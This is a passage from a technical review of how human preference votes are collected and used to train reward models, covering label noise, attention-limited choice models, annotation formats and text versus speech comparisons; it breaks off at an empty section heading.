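The calculation also assumes that errors are random, which may be why it does not explain the results in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). This study compared accurate labels at $1 each with less accurate ones at 10 cents on five language tasks. Buying only cheap labels worked best at budgets of up to $64, and buying only accurate ones worked best above $1,024. If the cheap labels were correct 70% of the time and their errors were random, they would provide 1.6 times as much signal per dollar as the accurate ones at any budget. Consistent errors are a likely reason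 that accurate labels worked better at large budgets, because a model eventually learns those errors too.

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of systematic errors in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, on a 100-point scale. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the researchers did not test whether removing them would produce a better reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out low-confidence votes, their reward model became less accurate, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help.

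### Why test sets still need repeated votes

A test set with one vote per pair can show which of two reward models is better, but it understates how accurate they are. Suppose one model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, another ranks 85% correctly, and each test vote is correct 73% of the time. The first model matches a vote when both are correct or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is 0.80 × 0.73 + 0.20 × 0.27 = 63.8%. The second model's is 66.1%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 2.3.

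Dorner and Hardt proved that one vote per item is best for ranking two models on a fixed budget, once the budget is large enough. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found no meaningful exceptions. The result assumes that errors in the votes do not favour the worse model. That assumption could fail if one reward model has learned to prefer long answers, as the test annotators do.

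A developer needs repeated votes to find the true accuracy. If two annotators vote on each of a few hundred pairs, the developer can estimate p from how often they agree, then use it to correct the measured accuracy. In the example, agreement of 61% implies that p is about 0.73, and (0.64 − 0.27)/0.46 recovers the true 80%. The correction is only approximate when some pairs are much harder than others.

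Stiennon and colleagues collected one vote on most comparisons, but drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. To choose between reward models, they used only test votes that annotators had cast with high confidence. The researchers set a confidence threshold for each annotator so that they expected to agree with 80% of that annotator's votes above it.

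Testing whether a model captures the spread of opinion takes many more votes per item than testing whether it matches the majority. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations of different ways to divide a budget between items and raters, based on real ratings of toxic comments, offensive language and chatbot safety. Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when the goal was to match the majority's answer, but more raters per item, often more than ten, worked better for matching the full range of answers. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind these results, reports that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough for a reliable test on at least one measure, which would cover 100 items with ten raters each.

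Even these numbers may be too low, because each rater has habits that affect their ratings of many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included such habits in similar simulations. On one measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for a chatbot-safety dataset and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

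A vote that splits 55–45 could mean that two answers are almost equally good. It could also mean that one is much worse but few annotators noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley-Terry model to separate these cases:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the score gap that annotators would perceive if they considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how much of that gap affects their choice, and η is the effect of anything else, such as the order of the answers or their formatting. At β = 1 and η = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and at β = 0, Δ has no effect.

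The idea comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people stop gathering information once it takes more effort than it is worth. β is one divided by the effort of getting information, so it is low when a difference is hard to check. For example, β would be lower for a wrong drug dose, which may take several minutes of research to spot, than for a spelling mistake, which takes a glance.

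| Pair | True gap Δ | Attention β | Share choosing the better answer | Votes for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar answers | 0.2 | 1 | 55% | about 270 |
| One answer hides a serious mistake | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | about 270 |
| The same mistake, easy to see | 2 | 1 | 88% | 3 |

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns a reward gap of 0.2 for each of the first two pairs. This is correct for the pair with similar answers, but it is a tenth of the true gap for the pair with the hidden mistake.

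The number of votes needed grows as 1/(β²Δ²), where β is attention and Δ is the score gap, so halving attention quadruples the number of votes. Xing proved that no method of analysing the votes can avoid this. A 5% error rate requires at least 3.24/(β²Δ²) votes, which is 81 for the hidden mistake. Choosing pairs more cleverly does not help either if annotators read them with the same attention.

More votes can also make us more confident that the worse answer is better. Suppose that answer A is worse than B by 1 point, annotators' attention to that difference is 0.3, and A's formatting adds 0.5 in its favour. The log-odds of choosing A are 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so 55% of annotators prefer the worse answer. A thousand votes would make us nearly certain that most annotators prefer A.

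Developers cannot tell from votes alone which of these explanations is right. Xing showed that for any set of vote shares and any true scores, some combination of attention and bias would produce exactly those shares. To separate the causes, developers need other evidence, such as a second set of votes from annotators who have had time to check the facts.

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

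If annotators are equally attentive to every pair and nothing else biases their choices, the learned scores shrink but keep their order. Unequal attention can change the order, even if the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true scores are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0.

This might happen if B and C have almost identical wording, but C has one wrong number, so the mistake stands out when they appear together. A is the best answer, but its wording is completely different, so comparing it with either of the others takes more effort. The fitted shares in the table come from training the Bradley-Terry model on unlimited votes, divided equally among the three pairs.

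| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Actual share choosing the first | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B above A although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model ranks items by the share of votes they win. A wins 60% of its votes, while B wins 64%, averaged from 40% against A and 88% against C.

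No set of scores can fit all three results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A over C must equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. Here the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the actual log-odds for A over C are 0.4.

The reversal requires very unequal attention. If annotators gave the same attention to both comparisons involving A, they would have to give more than about four times as much to the comparison between B and C. Smaller differences would distort the scores without changing the order. This could still make a policy worse, because its training depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as on the ranking.

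### Looking for the pattern in real votes

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in human votes from Chatbot Arena. The items were language models instead of individual answers. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs.

The test separates the observed log-odds into a part that a single score per model can explain and a circular part that it can't, as when A beats B and B beats C by wider margins than A beats C. The circular part made up 4.2% of the total. Some of this would appear by chance in any finite sample, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial datasets from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, with the same number of votes on each pair. The circular share averaged 2.5% in these datasets, exceeded 3.5% in 5% of them, and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1%.

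This is reasonably good evidence that no single score per model fits these votes exactly, but it does not show that limited attention is the cause. The votes combine many users and many kinds of prompt, which can create circular patterns even if every user reads carefully. For example, one model might beat another mainly on coding and lose to a third mainly on creative writing. The website also chose which models to pair. Counting each tie as half a win for each model raised the probability of seeing such a pattern by chance to 6%.

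Attention should matter most where answers are hard to check. Coding prompts fit this expectation, as their circular share exceeded chance by the most (8.1% compared with an expected 4.5%), though the difference was not statistically significant. But mathematical prompts had no excess, even though their answers can be just as hard to check.

The misfit was also small. Replacing the actual vote shares with the best single score for each model lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for chance. But these scores average over thousands of answers, while a reward model has to score answers one at a time. Hidden mistakes could distort the scores of individual answers much more.

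### Measuring attention directly

Xing also analysed an existing experiment that recorded both the true gap and the annotators' behaviour. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the correct answer and the exact gap.

Participants varied sixfold in how strongly a given gap between two options affected their choices. The number of votes needed to settle a close pair grows with the inverse square of this sensitivity, so the least sensitive participant would need to cast about 36 times as many votes as the most sensitive. The differences in sensitivity reflect eyesight and skill as well as attention.

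People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. A choice carried 0.33 bits about the direction and size of the gap together, but almost nothing about its size alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. That is little for one trial, but an annotation website can record response times without extra effort from annotators.

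A fast choice between two chatbot answers may be hard to interpret. An annotator who misses a hidden mistake might choose quickly because one answer looks better, and the short response time would then make the comparison look easy even though the choice was wrong. The experiment used bars with no hidden details of this kind, so it can't show how often this would happen.

### Fatigue and time per vote

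There is little direct evidence on how fatigue affects votes. Broukhim and colleagues' participants sped up over 20 comparisons, but their average ratings did not change. Comparisons of written answers took 79 seconds each on average, so a session lasted less than half an hour, which may be too short to cause much fatigue. Stable averages also do not prove that participants kept paying attention, because someone who has stopped reading carefully can still give the same average score.

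Stiennon and colleagues had a better check for gradual changes. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. If annotators had stopped paying attention, their preference between the two would have moved towards 50%, but it stayed roughly constant throughout the project. However, they also trained their annotators, gave them feedback and dismissed the weakest, so the result may not apply to anonymous crowdworkers.

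Attention checks remove only the most careless annotators. The checks often use an obviously bad answer, which takes far less effort to notice than a subtle mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who passed such checks still gave inconsistent ratings.

The trained annotators who worked for Liu and colleagues spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. In Xing's model, when attention is low, the information in a vote grows with the square of attention. Doubling the time spent on each comparison halves the number of votes per hour, so it is worthwhile if it raises attention by more than 41%, since 1.41² is about 2. Spending five minutes instead of ten seconds would have to multiply attention by about 5.5 to be worthwhile.

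An increase that large is plausible for a hidden factual error, which an annotator may miss without looking it up, but not when one answer is obviously better or the two are equally good. Developers could therefore use quick votes for most comparisons and save slow ones for answers that might contain subtle mistakes.

Discussion is another way to direct people's attention to what they missed. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers working separately agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but they agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from people deferring to a colleague instead of noticing something new. Xing leaves the effect of extra time, information and AI assistance on human votes to future experiments.

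## What annotators are asked and how they answer

An annotator who compares two outputs usually knows more than which one is better. One may be far better or only slightly better, both may be poor, or one may win only because it is shorter. A simple choice between the two records only which one the annotator prefers. Interfaces that also record these details can get more information from each judgement, but they take more time and effort and may lead to more mistakes.

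The most information an answer can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers:

| What the annotator answers | Possible answers | Most information | Outputs to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 | 1 bit | 2 |
| A, B or a tie | 3 | 1.6 bits | 2 |
| Slightly better, better or much better, in either direction | 6 | 2.6 bits | 2 |
| A rating on a five-point scale | 5 | 2.3 bits | 1 |
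| A or B, plus which of seven features mattered most | 14 | 3.8 bits | 2 |

Annotators' actual answers provide less information than the answer scale allows. If an annotator uses "better" and "much better" interchangeably, the distinction is meaningless. A training formula that uses only which response won also discards the strength of the preference.

### Ties and strength of preference

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators judged the same pairs of chatbot answers in two ways. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six options, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and wrote down their reasons.

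The interface had no option for a tie, because the NVIDIA team wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Annotators could mark both answers as invalid, but only if both were very bad. Some still wrote in their reasons that the answers were equal. The votes averaged about zero in 22% of pairs, and the team left those pairs out of training.

Undecided annotators may also be influenced by something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. The second answer was preferred 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, and most of that difference came from "slightly better" judgements. Order may not be the cause, though, because the second answer also got the higher helpfulness rating more often. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

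Annotators who must choose one answer need a rule for equally good answers, and the reward model learns that rule too. NVIDIA told annotators in its guidelines to prefer the shorter answer when all else was equal. This may be sensible for a chatbot, but the resulting preference for brevity comes from the guidelines rather than the annotators' own judgement.

Allowing ties avoids this problem and provides direct evidence that a score gap is small. Forced votes can show this too, but it takes many of them. If 100 votes split evenly, the true share could still be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, a score gap of up to 0.4 in either direction. But a tie is also the easiest answer for someone who has not looked closely. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* called ties only when two segments were close, so the good results with them don't show whether human ties are as useful.

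The NVIDIA team tried two ways of using the strength of a preference. With m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the formulas are

margin loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The margin loss subtracts m from the predicted gap before calculating the loss, so the reward model needs a wider gap to reach a low loss when the preference is strong. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by three for a "much better" verdict. If annotators call answer A much better and the reward model already scores it 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss therefore still pushes the model strongly to widen the gap, even though the pair is already in the right order. If the reward model scores A 3 points lower instead, the scaled loss is 9.1 and the margin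 loss 6.0.

The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on about 6,800 pairs. The models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. Recording preference strength therefore helped a little, but only with the scaled loss.

Weighting votes by preference strength also changes what the scores mean. Suppose 60% of annotators call A slightly better and 40% call B much better. An ordinary reward model scores A higher. The scaled loss gives each "much better" vote three times the weight of a "slightly better" vote, so B's votes total 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and A's total 0.6. The reward model then scores B higher, as if 67% of people preferred it. That may be an improvement if the minority noticed a serious mistake, but not if they just tend to choose strong ratings. NVIDIA avoided many such cases by averaging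 the votes on each pair and dropping pairs with large disagreements.

### Ratings or choices

Ratings worked about as well as choices. A reward model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained only on choices scored 92.7. This difference is too small to be meaningful, especially since the team also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.

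Training on the ratings first and then the choices worked slightly better, with a score of 93.7. When the team replaced the choices with pairs derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than with ratings alone, so the choices evidently contained information that the ratings lacked. A five-point scale is coarse, and annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

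Ratings have the advantage of a fixed scale, so a developer can use a model trained on them to discard, for example, every answer that scores below 3 out of 4. The best model that also trained on choices gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The experiment cannot show which format takes less work, because every annotator used both. It may also make choices look better than they otherwise would. The annotators rated five qualities of each answer just before choosing, and people who only have to choose may read less carefully.

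Agreement figures are a poor way to compare formats. The reported kappa is 0.878 for the choices and 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings, but the figure for choices depends heavily on filtering. The raw choices had a kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the team kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed widely, then to 0.878 when they dropped pairs with an average near zero. Keeping the three closest of five votes would raise agreement even if everyone answered at random. These kappas also penalise large disagreements more than small ones, so they are not comparable with figures for simple A-or-B choices. A fair test would give the same outputs to similar groups of annotators and filter both sets of answers in the same way.

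The filtering improved the reward model's score as well as the agreement figure. When the team put the pairs with wide disagreements back, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the votes on each pair lowered it further to 92.3.

In robot learning, a rating also halves the video an annotator watches per judgement, because it covers one clip instead of two. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) add in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that someone comparing two bad clips cannot record that both are bad. Their method, R4, repeatedly takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by the total reward the model predicts, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the average squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

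An earlier rating-based method pulled the predicted total rewards for all "good" clips towards the same value, which can rule out the true reward function. R4 uses only the order of the classes, so two good clips can have very different totals. Each rating can contribute to many comparisons. If an annotator divides 100 clips evenly among five classes, there are 4,000 pairs of clips from different classes. These comparisons are far from independent, since 100 five-point ratings contain at most 232 bits of information.

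Ratings imply comparisons in this way only if "good" means the same thing throughout. Kharyal and colleagues' proofs assume error-free ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often gave quite different scores to nearly identical chatbot answers. Raters' standards also tend to rise as a robot improves. R4 therefore allows the classes to change during training, so that poor clips can be divided into several classes at first and grouped into one later.

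Kharyal and colleagues also collected human ratings on two robot tasks. Their method, R4, outperformed the earlier rating-based method, although results varied a lot between participants. Participants reported a low mental workload. The result shows that R4 makes better use of ratings, but it doesn't show that the same people would have taught the robots less effectively with choices. In a 2024 study they cite, by White and colleagues, people found ratings less demanding than choices and succeeded more often when giving ratings.

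### Asking for the reason

Neither a rating nor a strong preference shows why an annotator thinks an output is better. If someone prefers a car that is both faster and closer to the centre of its lane, either feature could be the reason. Further comparisons can show which feature mattered, but asking the annotator may be quicker.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two simulated drives and then name the feature most responsible for their preference. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. The method assumes that

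P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × difference in f between the drives),

where β measures how reliably people identify the main reason. Naming speed therefore raises the estimated weight on speed relative to the other features that differ.

Ten participants answered 20 questions with the extra feature question and 20 without it. The researchers learned two rewards for each person, one from each set of answers, and showed the person the drives each reward produced in ten new situations. Participants chose the drive from the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time, and rated these drives as significantly closer to what they wanted. The 100 choices are weaker evidence than 100 independent choices would be, because they compare only ten pairs of learned rewards.

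Feature questions may also improve the comparisons. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated how strongly a difference in reward affected people's choices. For a gap of 0.5 on their scale, the estimates imply that people picked the better drive 69% of the time with ordinary questions and 94% with feature questions. Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of pairs, because when the software planned to ask about features, it picked drives that differed in only a few of them. Participants found the feature questions useful despite the extra work.

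Letting people say they don't know helps. In simulations with one true reward, this option raised the probability the software assigned to reward weights close to the true ones from about 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the software also chose its questions by predicting which ones people would skip, the probability fell to 0.23.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) learned more from each explanation by also using the features people did not mention. Their participants chose between mushrooms with six features, such as colour, smell and weight. If someone prefers mushroom A and mentions only its colour and smell, the method assumes that the other four features did not matter. It then creates new training pairs by swapping those features between the mushrooms while keeping A as the winner. Four features can be swapped in 15 combinations, so one answer can produce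 up to 15 extra pairs. If the person cared about weight but forgot to mention it, some of those pairs may have the wrong winner.

The researchers divided 36 people into three groups of 12, and each person answered 30 questions. The first group only chose between mushrooms. The second also said which mushroom was better on each feature. The third did both and described the important features in words. As in many robot studies, participants applied scoring rules the researchers had given them rather than their own tastes.

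The answers that included descriptions produced the most accurate reward models, especially when only a few features affected the score. They were not significantly slower or more frustrating to give than simple choices. The checklist without descriptions was harder, slower and more frustrating than simple choices.

The description group found the task easier than the checklist group did. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters is more natural than judging every feature, but the description group had to judge every feature too, so the result is odd. Chance differences between the groups may partly explain it. With 12 people per group, a test like this usually misses differences smaller than about one standard deviation, so the study is only weak evidence that descriptions take no extra effort.

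Both methods rely on a known list of features that people can understand. Peng and colleagues point out that swapping features is harder with text, since nobody can simply exchange the toxicity of two chatbot answers. Free-form explanations do not need a list, but they did not help in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. When the NVIDIA team trained a model to write the annotators' reasons before naming the winner, it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model that named only the winner. The explanations averaged about 100 words and had no fixed structure, which may have made them hard to learn from. They could still help a developer check what annotators say they are judging. An AI model classified 61% of them as discussing correctness or completeness, and 24% as discussing length.

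### Saying what to change

An annotator can also describe how to improve one output instead of comparing two. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) showed people one robot movement at a time and asked how it should change. Someone might type "move farther from the stove".

The method converts this sentence into comparisons in three steps:

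1. A neural network represents the movement as a list of numbers, and a language model represents the sentence as another list of the same length.
2. Adding the two lists gives the representation of an imaginary movement that is farther from the stove. The reward model learns to score it above the original.
3. The person could have asked for other changes, such as moving faster, but did not. The reward model therefore also learns to score the requested change above a sample of those alternatives.

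The two networks first have to learn which changes in movement correspond to which sentences. For the tests on a real robot arm, the researchers collected 321 movements and 496 sentences, most of them variations written by an AI model. The number of questions each user answers does not include this preparation.

Ten people taught the arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They answered 20 questions with each method and, after every five, rated the best movement found so far. These ratings were significantly higher overall with language feedback, and the method's average survey score was 23.9% higher. Each answer took only 11.3% less time, including typing, even though people watched one movement instead of two. Writing must have used up much of the time they saved by watching less.

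Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time efficiency of language feedback, while only one was satisfied with that of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for language feedback, so comparisons may still suit sessions in which people answer hundreds of questions. The language method also has trouble with feedback about objects missing from the data used to prepare it.

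### Comparing groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for comparing groups of clips. The interface arranges the clips in a wheel-shaped chart with similar movements next to each other. Users select two groups, remove any clips that do not belong, and say which group is better. The design relies on people's ability to see at a glance that, for example, several robots have fallen over and several others are still standing.

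A choice between two groups of eight clips implies 64 comparisons between individual clips. The software records only eight of them, chosen so that each clip appears at least once. When the researchers recorded all 64, the policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to teach the one-legged Hopper robot to move forward. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface.

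| | Groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final reward | 1,043 | 648 |
| Wrong comparisons | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Rated as more efficient and useful | Yes | No |
| Rated as easier to use | No | Yes |

The difference in reward between the two interfaces was not statistically significant. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, and a result at least that favourable would occur 17% of the time if the two interfaces were equally good. Users recorded 86.7% more comparisons on average with the group interface, but one decision about two groups can count as eight comparisons, so they did not necessarily make 86.7% more judgements. Several participants found the group interface harder to learn or more mentally demanding.

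Kompatscher and colleagues used simulated users to separate the effect of making more comparisons from the effect of choosing better ones. Across six tasks, those who explored the clips and compared groups got significantly better policies than those who compared pairs, but they also supplied more comparisons (690 on average instead of 400). When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons, the advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant, and groups selected by the software alone did worse than pairs.

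Most of the benefit of simply grouping clips therefore seems to come from recording more comparisons in the same time. Letting users choose the clips may also help, but the simulated users chose groups by reading the true rewards, which a person cannot do. The researchers recommend showing no more than about 200 clips at once. Long text would be harder to group this way, because people cannot judge eight essays at a glance.

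### Changing the question

Even when a question has only two possible answers, people can interpret it differently from how the training formula assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves away. On path A it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, and on path B it makes three moves towards its destination and finds no coin.

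Path A has earned −2 points so far and path B has earned −3. The usual training formula, which Christiano and colleagues also used, compares these totals and predicts that 73% of people will choose A. But the vehicle can still finish with 45 points after path B and only 40 after path A, so a person who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer B. A formula based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, predicts that more than 99% of people will choose B.

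If people judge by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judge by total reward, it may learn to reward driving away from the destination. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this. A developer can change the model's assumption to match how people judge, or try to get annotators to judge by total reward.

Regret depends on what annotators believe will happen after the clip ends. Someone who expects the vehicle to drive straight to its destination has good reason to choose B, while someone who expects it to get lost on either path might as well choose the coin. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree if they have different beliefs about what the agent can do. The participants in this study had driven the vehicle themselves before they compared paths, but annotators judging an unfamiliar robot may have little idea of its abilities.

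The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules and then tried three ways to move their choices towards one formula or the other: displaying each path's total or regret, training people to calculate one of the two, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" In the alternative versions, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

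| Intervention | People per condition | Moved choices towards totals | Moved choices towards regret | Improved the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes | Regret only |
| Training on one task, then choosing on another | 10 | Yes | No | Both |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant effect | Both |

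Displaying the number worked, but it requires knowing the true reward, so it can't be done in ordinary use. Training is more practical. It had a clear effect when people stayed on the same task, but those trained to calculate regret did not apply it to a new task. Fatigue may be the reason, since they reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to calculate totals. The untrained group also already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

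Changing the question is easy, but the effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, 10 people per condition answered each version of the question. Neither alternative significantly moved choices towards its intended target. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the points earned and the vehicle's final position, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret.

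The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers didn't use a statistical test to judge whether a learned reward had improved. They compared how often it led to nearly optimal driving when learned from different amounts of data. One result also suggests that agreement with a formula should not be the only goal. People trained to compare totals did so more consistently than untrained people, but the rewards learned from their choices were worse. The researchers attribute this to data that could not distinguish between several possible reward functions.

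Clearer instructions can help with language models too. In Liu and colleagues' test, telling annotators what to look for improved the reward model. Giving them search engines and other tools as well had a larger effect, perhaps because clearer instructions don't help annotators who lack the facts they need to answer.

### Whether steering changes the preference

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are trying to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. This answers a possible objection that a developer who trains people to answer in a particular way is no longer measuring their preferences. It fairly describes the delivery task, where everyone had learned the same scoring rules and had to apply them differently for each of the two questions. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could also check whether the learned reward came closer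 to it.

Nobody can make that check for real preferences, where the distinction is also less clear. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that people often form a judgement only when asked for one, in which case the wording may help create the preference. Guidelines can also specify what people should value. NVIDIA told annotators to call a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one, and to prefer the shorter of two equal answers. Such rules may produce a better chatbot, but the reward model then learns NVIDIA's standard, and high agreement between annotators mainly shows that they understood it.

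Annotators may not report their own preferences even when the question is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow.

Developers can test whether a revised question steers annotators by giving two groups the same pairs, one with a neutral question and the other with the revised one. If the revised question makes the votes more consistent without changing which outputs win, it has probably reduced noise. If different outputs win, the groups are judging different things, and the developer has to decide which the reward model should learn. People who never saw the guidelines can then judge the trained policy to check whether its users share the standard it learned.

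## Text, speech and video

Whether annotators read, hear or watch an output can affect how long each judgement takes, how reliable it is and which output they prefer. A reader can skim a long answer or look back at an earlier sentence, while a listener has to follow every word at the speaker's pace. A video of a robot shows how smoothly it moves, which a written report of the same run may leave out.

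### The same answers, read or heard

Broukhim and colleagues compared text and speech in a controlled experiment. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot answers, and turned all 200 answers into recordings with text-to-speech software. They randomly assigned people to read or listen, and 94 passed an attention check. Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text and received the two answers one after the other. They rated each answer on a 100-point scale without seeing the number, then chose the one they preferred or called a tie. Listeners had to play each recording to the end once and could then replay it.

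| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per comparison | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Average session | 27 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Difficulty, as rated by participants (out of 5) | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Reliability of one person's rating | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of an average of about nine ratings | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Average gap between ratings when someone picked a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |

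At the study's pay rate of $12 an hour, a comparison cost about 26 cents in text and 45 cents in speech. Speech comparisons took longer partly because listeners also rated the sound quality of each recording.

By the Spearman-Brown formula, three listeners have a combined reliability of 0.58 and five have 0.69, compared with 0.49 and 0.61 for readers. If these figures are right, speech needs about 30% fewer raters than text for the same reliability, and takes only about 20% more total annotation time. But the difference in reliability could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). When the researchers measured agreement on winners instead of ratings, readers agreed slightly more than listeners, though that difference could be chance too. Since speech may not need fewer raters, it is safer to budget for the full 72% increase in time.

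### Whether readers and listeners prefer the same answers

For each of 100 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues checked whether readers and listeners gave the same answer the higher average rating. The two groups agreed on 53 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

Readers and listeners can disagree with each other even when reliability is good in both groups, because reliability measures only how well people agree with others who used the same medium. If every reader preferred thorough answers and every listener preferred short ones, reliability would be perfect in both groups.

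The reliability figures also cover all 200 answers, whereas the winner depends only on the difference between two answers to one prompt. If everyone rated both replies to a greeting at around 80 and both replies to a hard question at around 50, the ratings would be very reliable but would show almost nothing about which reply to either prompt is better.

Panels that use the same medium also often disagree about winners. For 30 of the prompts, the researchers repeatedly split each group at random, and the two halves chose the same winner 54% of the time for text and 56% for speech. Each half had only four or five ratings per answer, so full panels would agree more often, about 59% of the time if the rating differences roughly follow a normal distribution. The standard error on 100 prompts is five percentage points, so the 53% agreement between readers and listeners is only slightly lower than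 we would expect if they had identical preferences. The expected figure may be higher for the full set, since ratings of those 30 prompts were less reliable than average.

The size of people's preferences provides better evidence. The researchers modelled the gap between each person's two ratings and found that the medium's effect on it varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 13 points (p < 0.001). Averaged over all prompts, the medium did not favour either answer. It therefore seems to change how strongly people prefer one answer, but it is less clear how often it changes which answer they prefer.

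Reversals may be more common when an answer depends on context. Forty of the prompts made sense only given the previous turn of the conversation. Readers and listeners preferred different answers for 68% of these, compared with 35% of the other prompts. Random errors push disagreement towards 50% but not past it, so the 68% suggests real reversals, although 40 prompts are too few to be sure.

The three prompts with the largest differences suggest how reversals might happen. The table shows average ratings.

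| Request | Answers | Readers (A, B) | Listeners (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interesting fact about fish | A gives three facts and B gives one | 82, 48 | 58, 91 |
| A six-month wrestling storyline | B tells a richer story but crowns the champion after three months and stops midway | 73, 45 | 73, 90 |
| Something lighter to watch | B adds an invented conversation after its recommendation | 66, 68 | 75, 34 |

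Listeners have to sit through the invented conversation, which readers can skip, and a six-month plan is harder to check by ear than on a page. These are the most extreme of 100 cases, each rated by about nine people, so chance has probably exaggerated the differences.

If majorities of readers and listeners really disagree on, say, 20% of pairs, a reward model that predicted readers' majorities perfectly would match listeners' majorities only 80% of the time. Collecting more votes from readers could not raise that figure. Broukhim and colleagues did not train any reward models, so they did not measure how large this loss would be in practice.

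### Rating gaps, length and order

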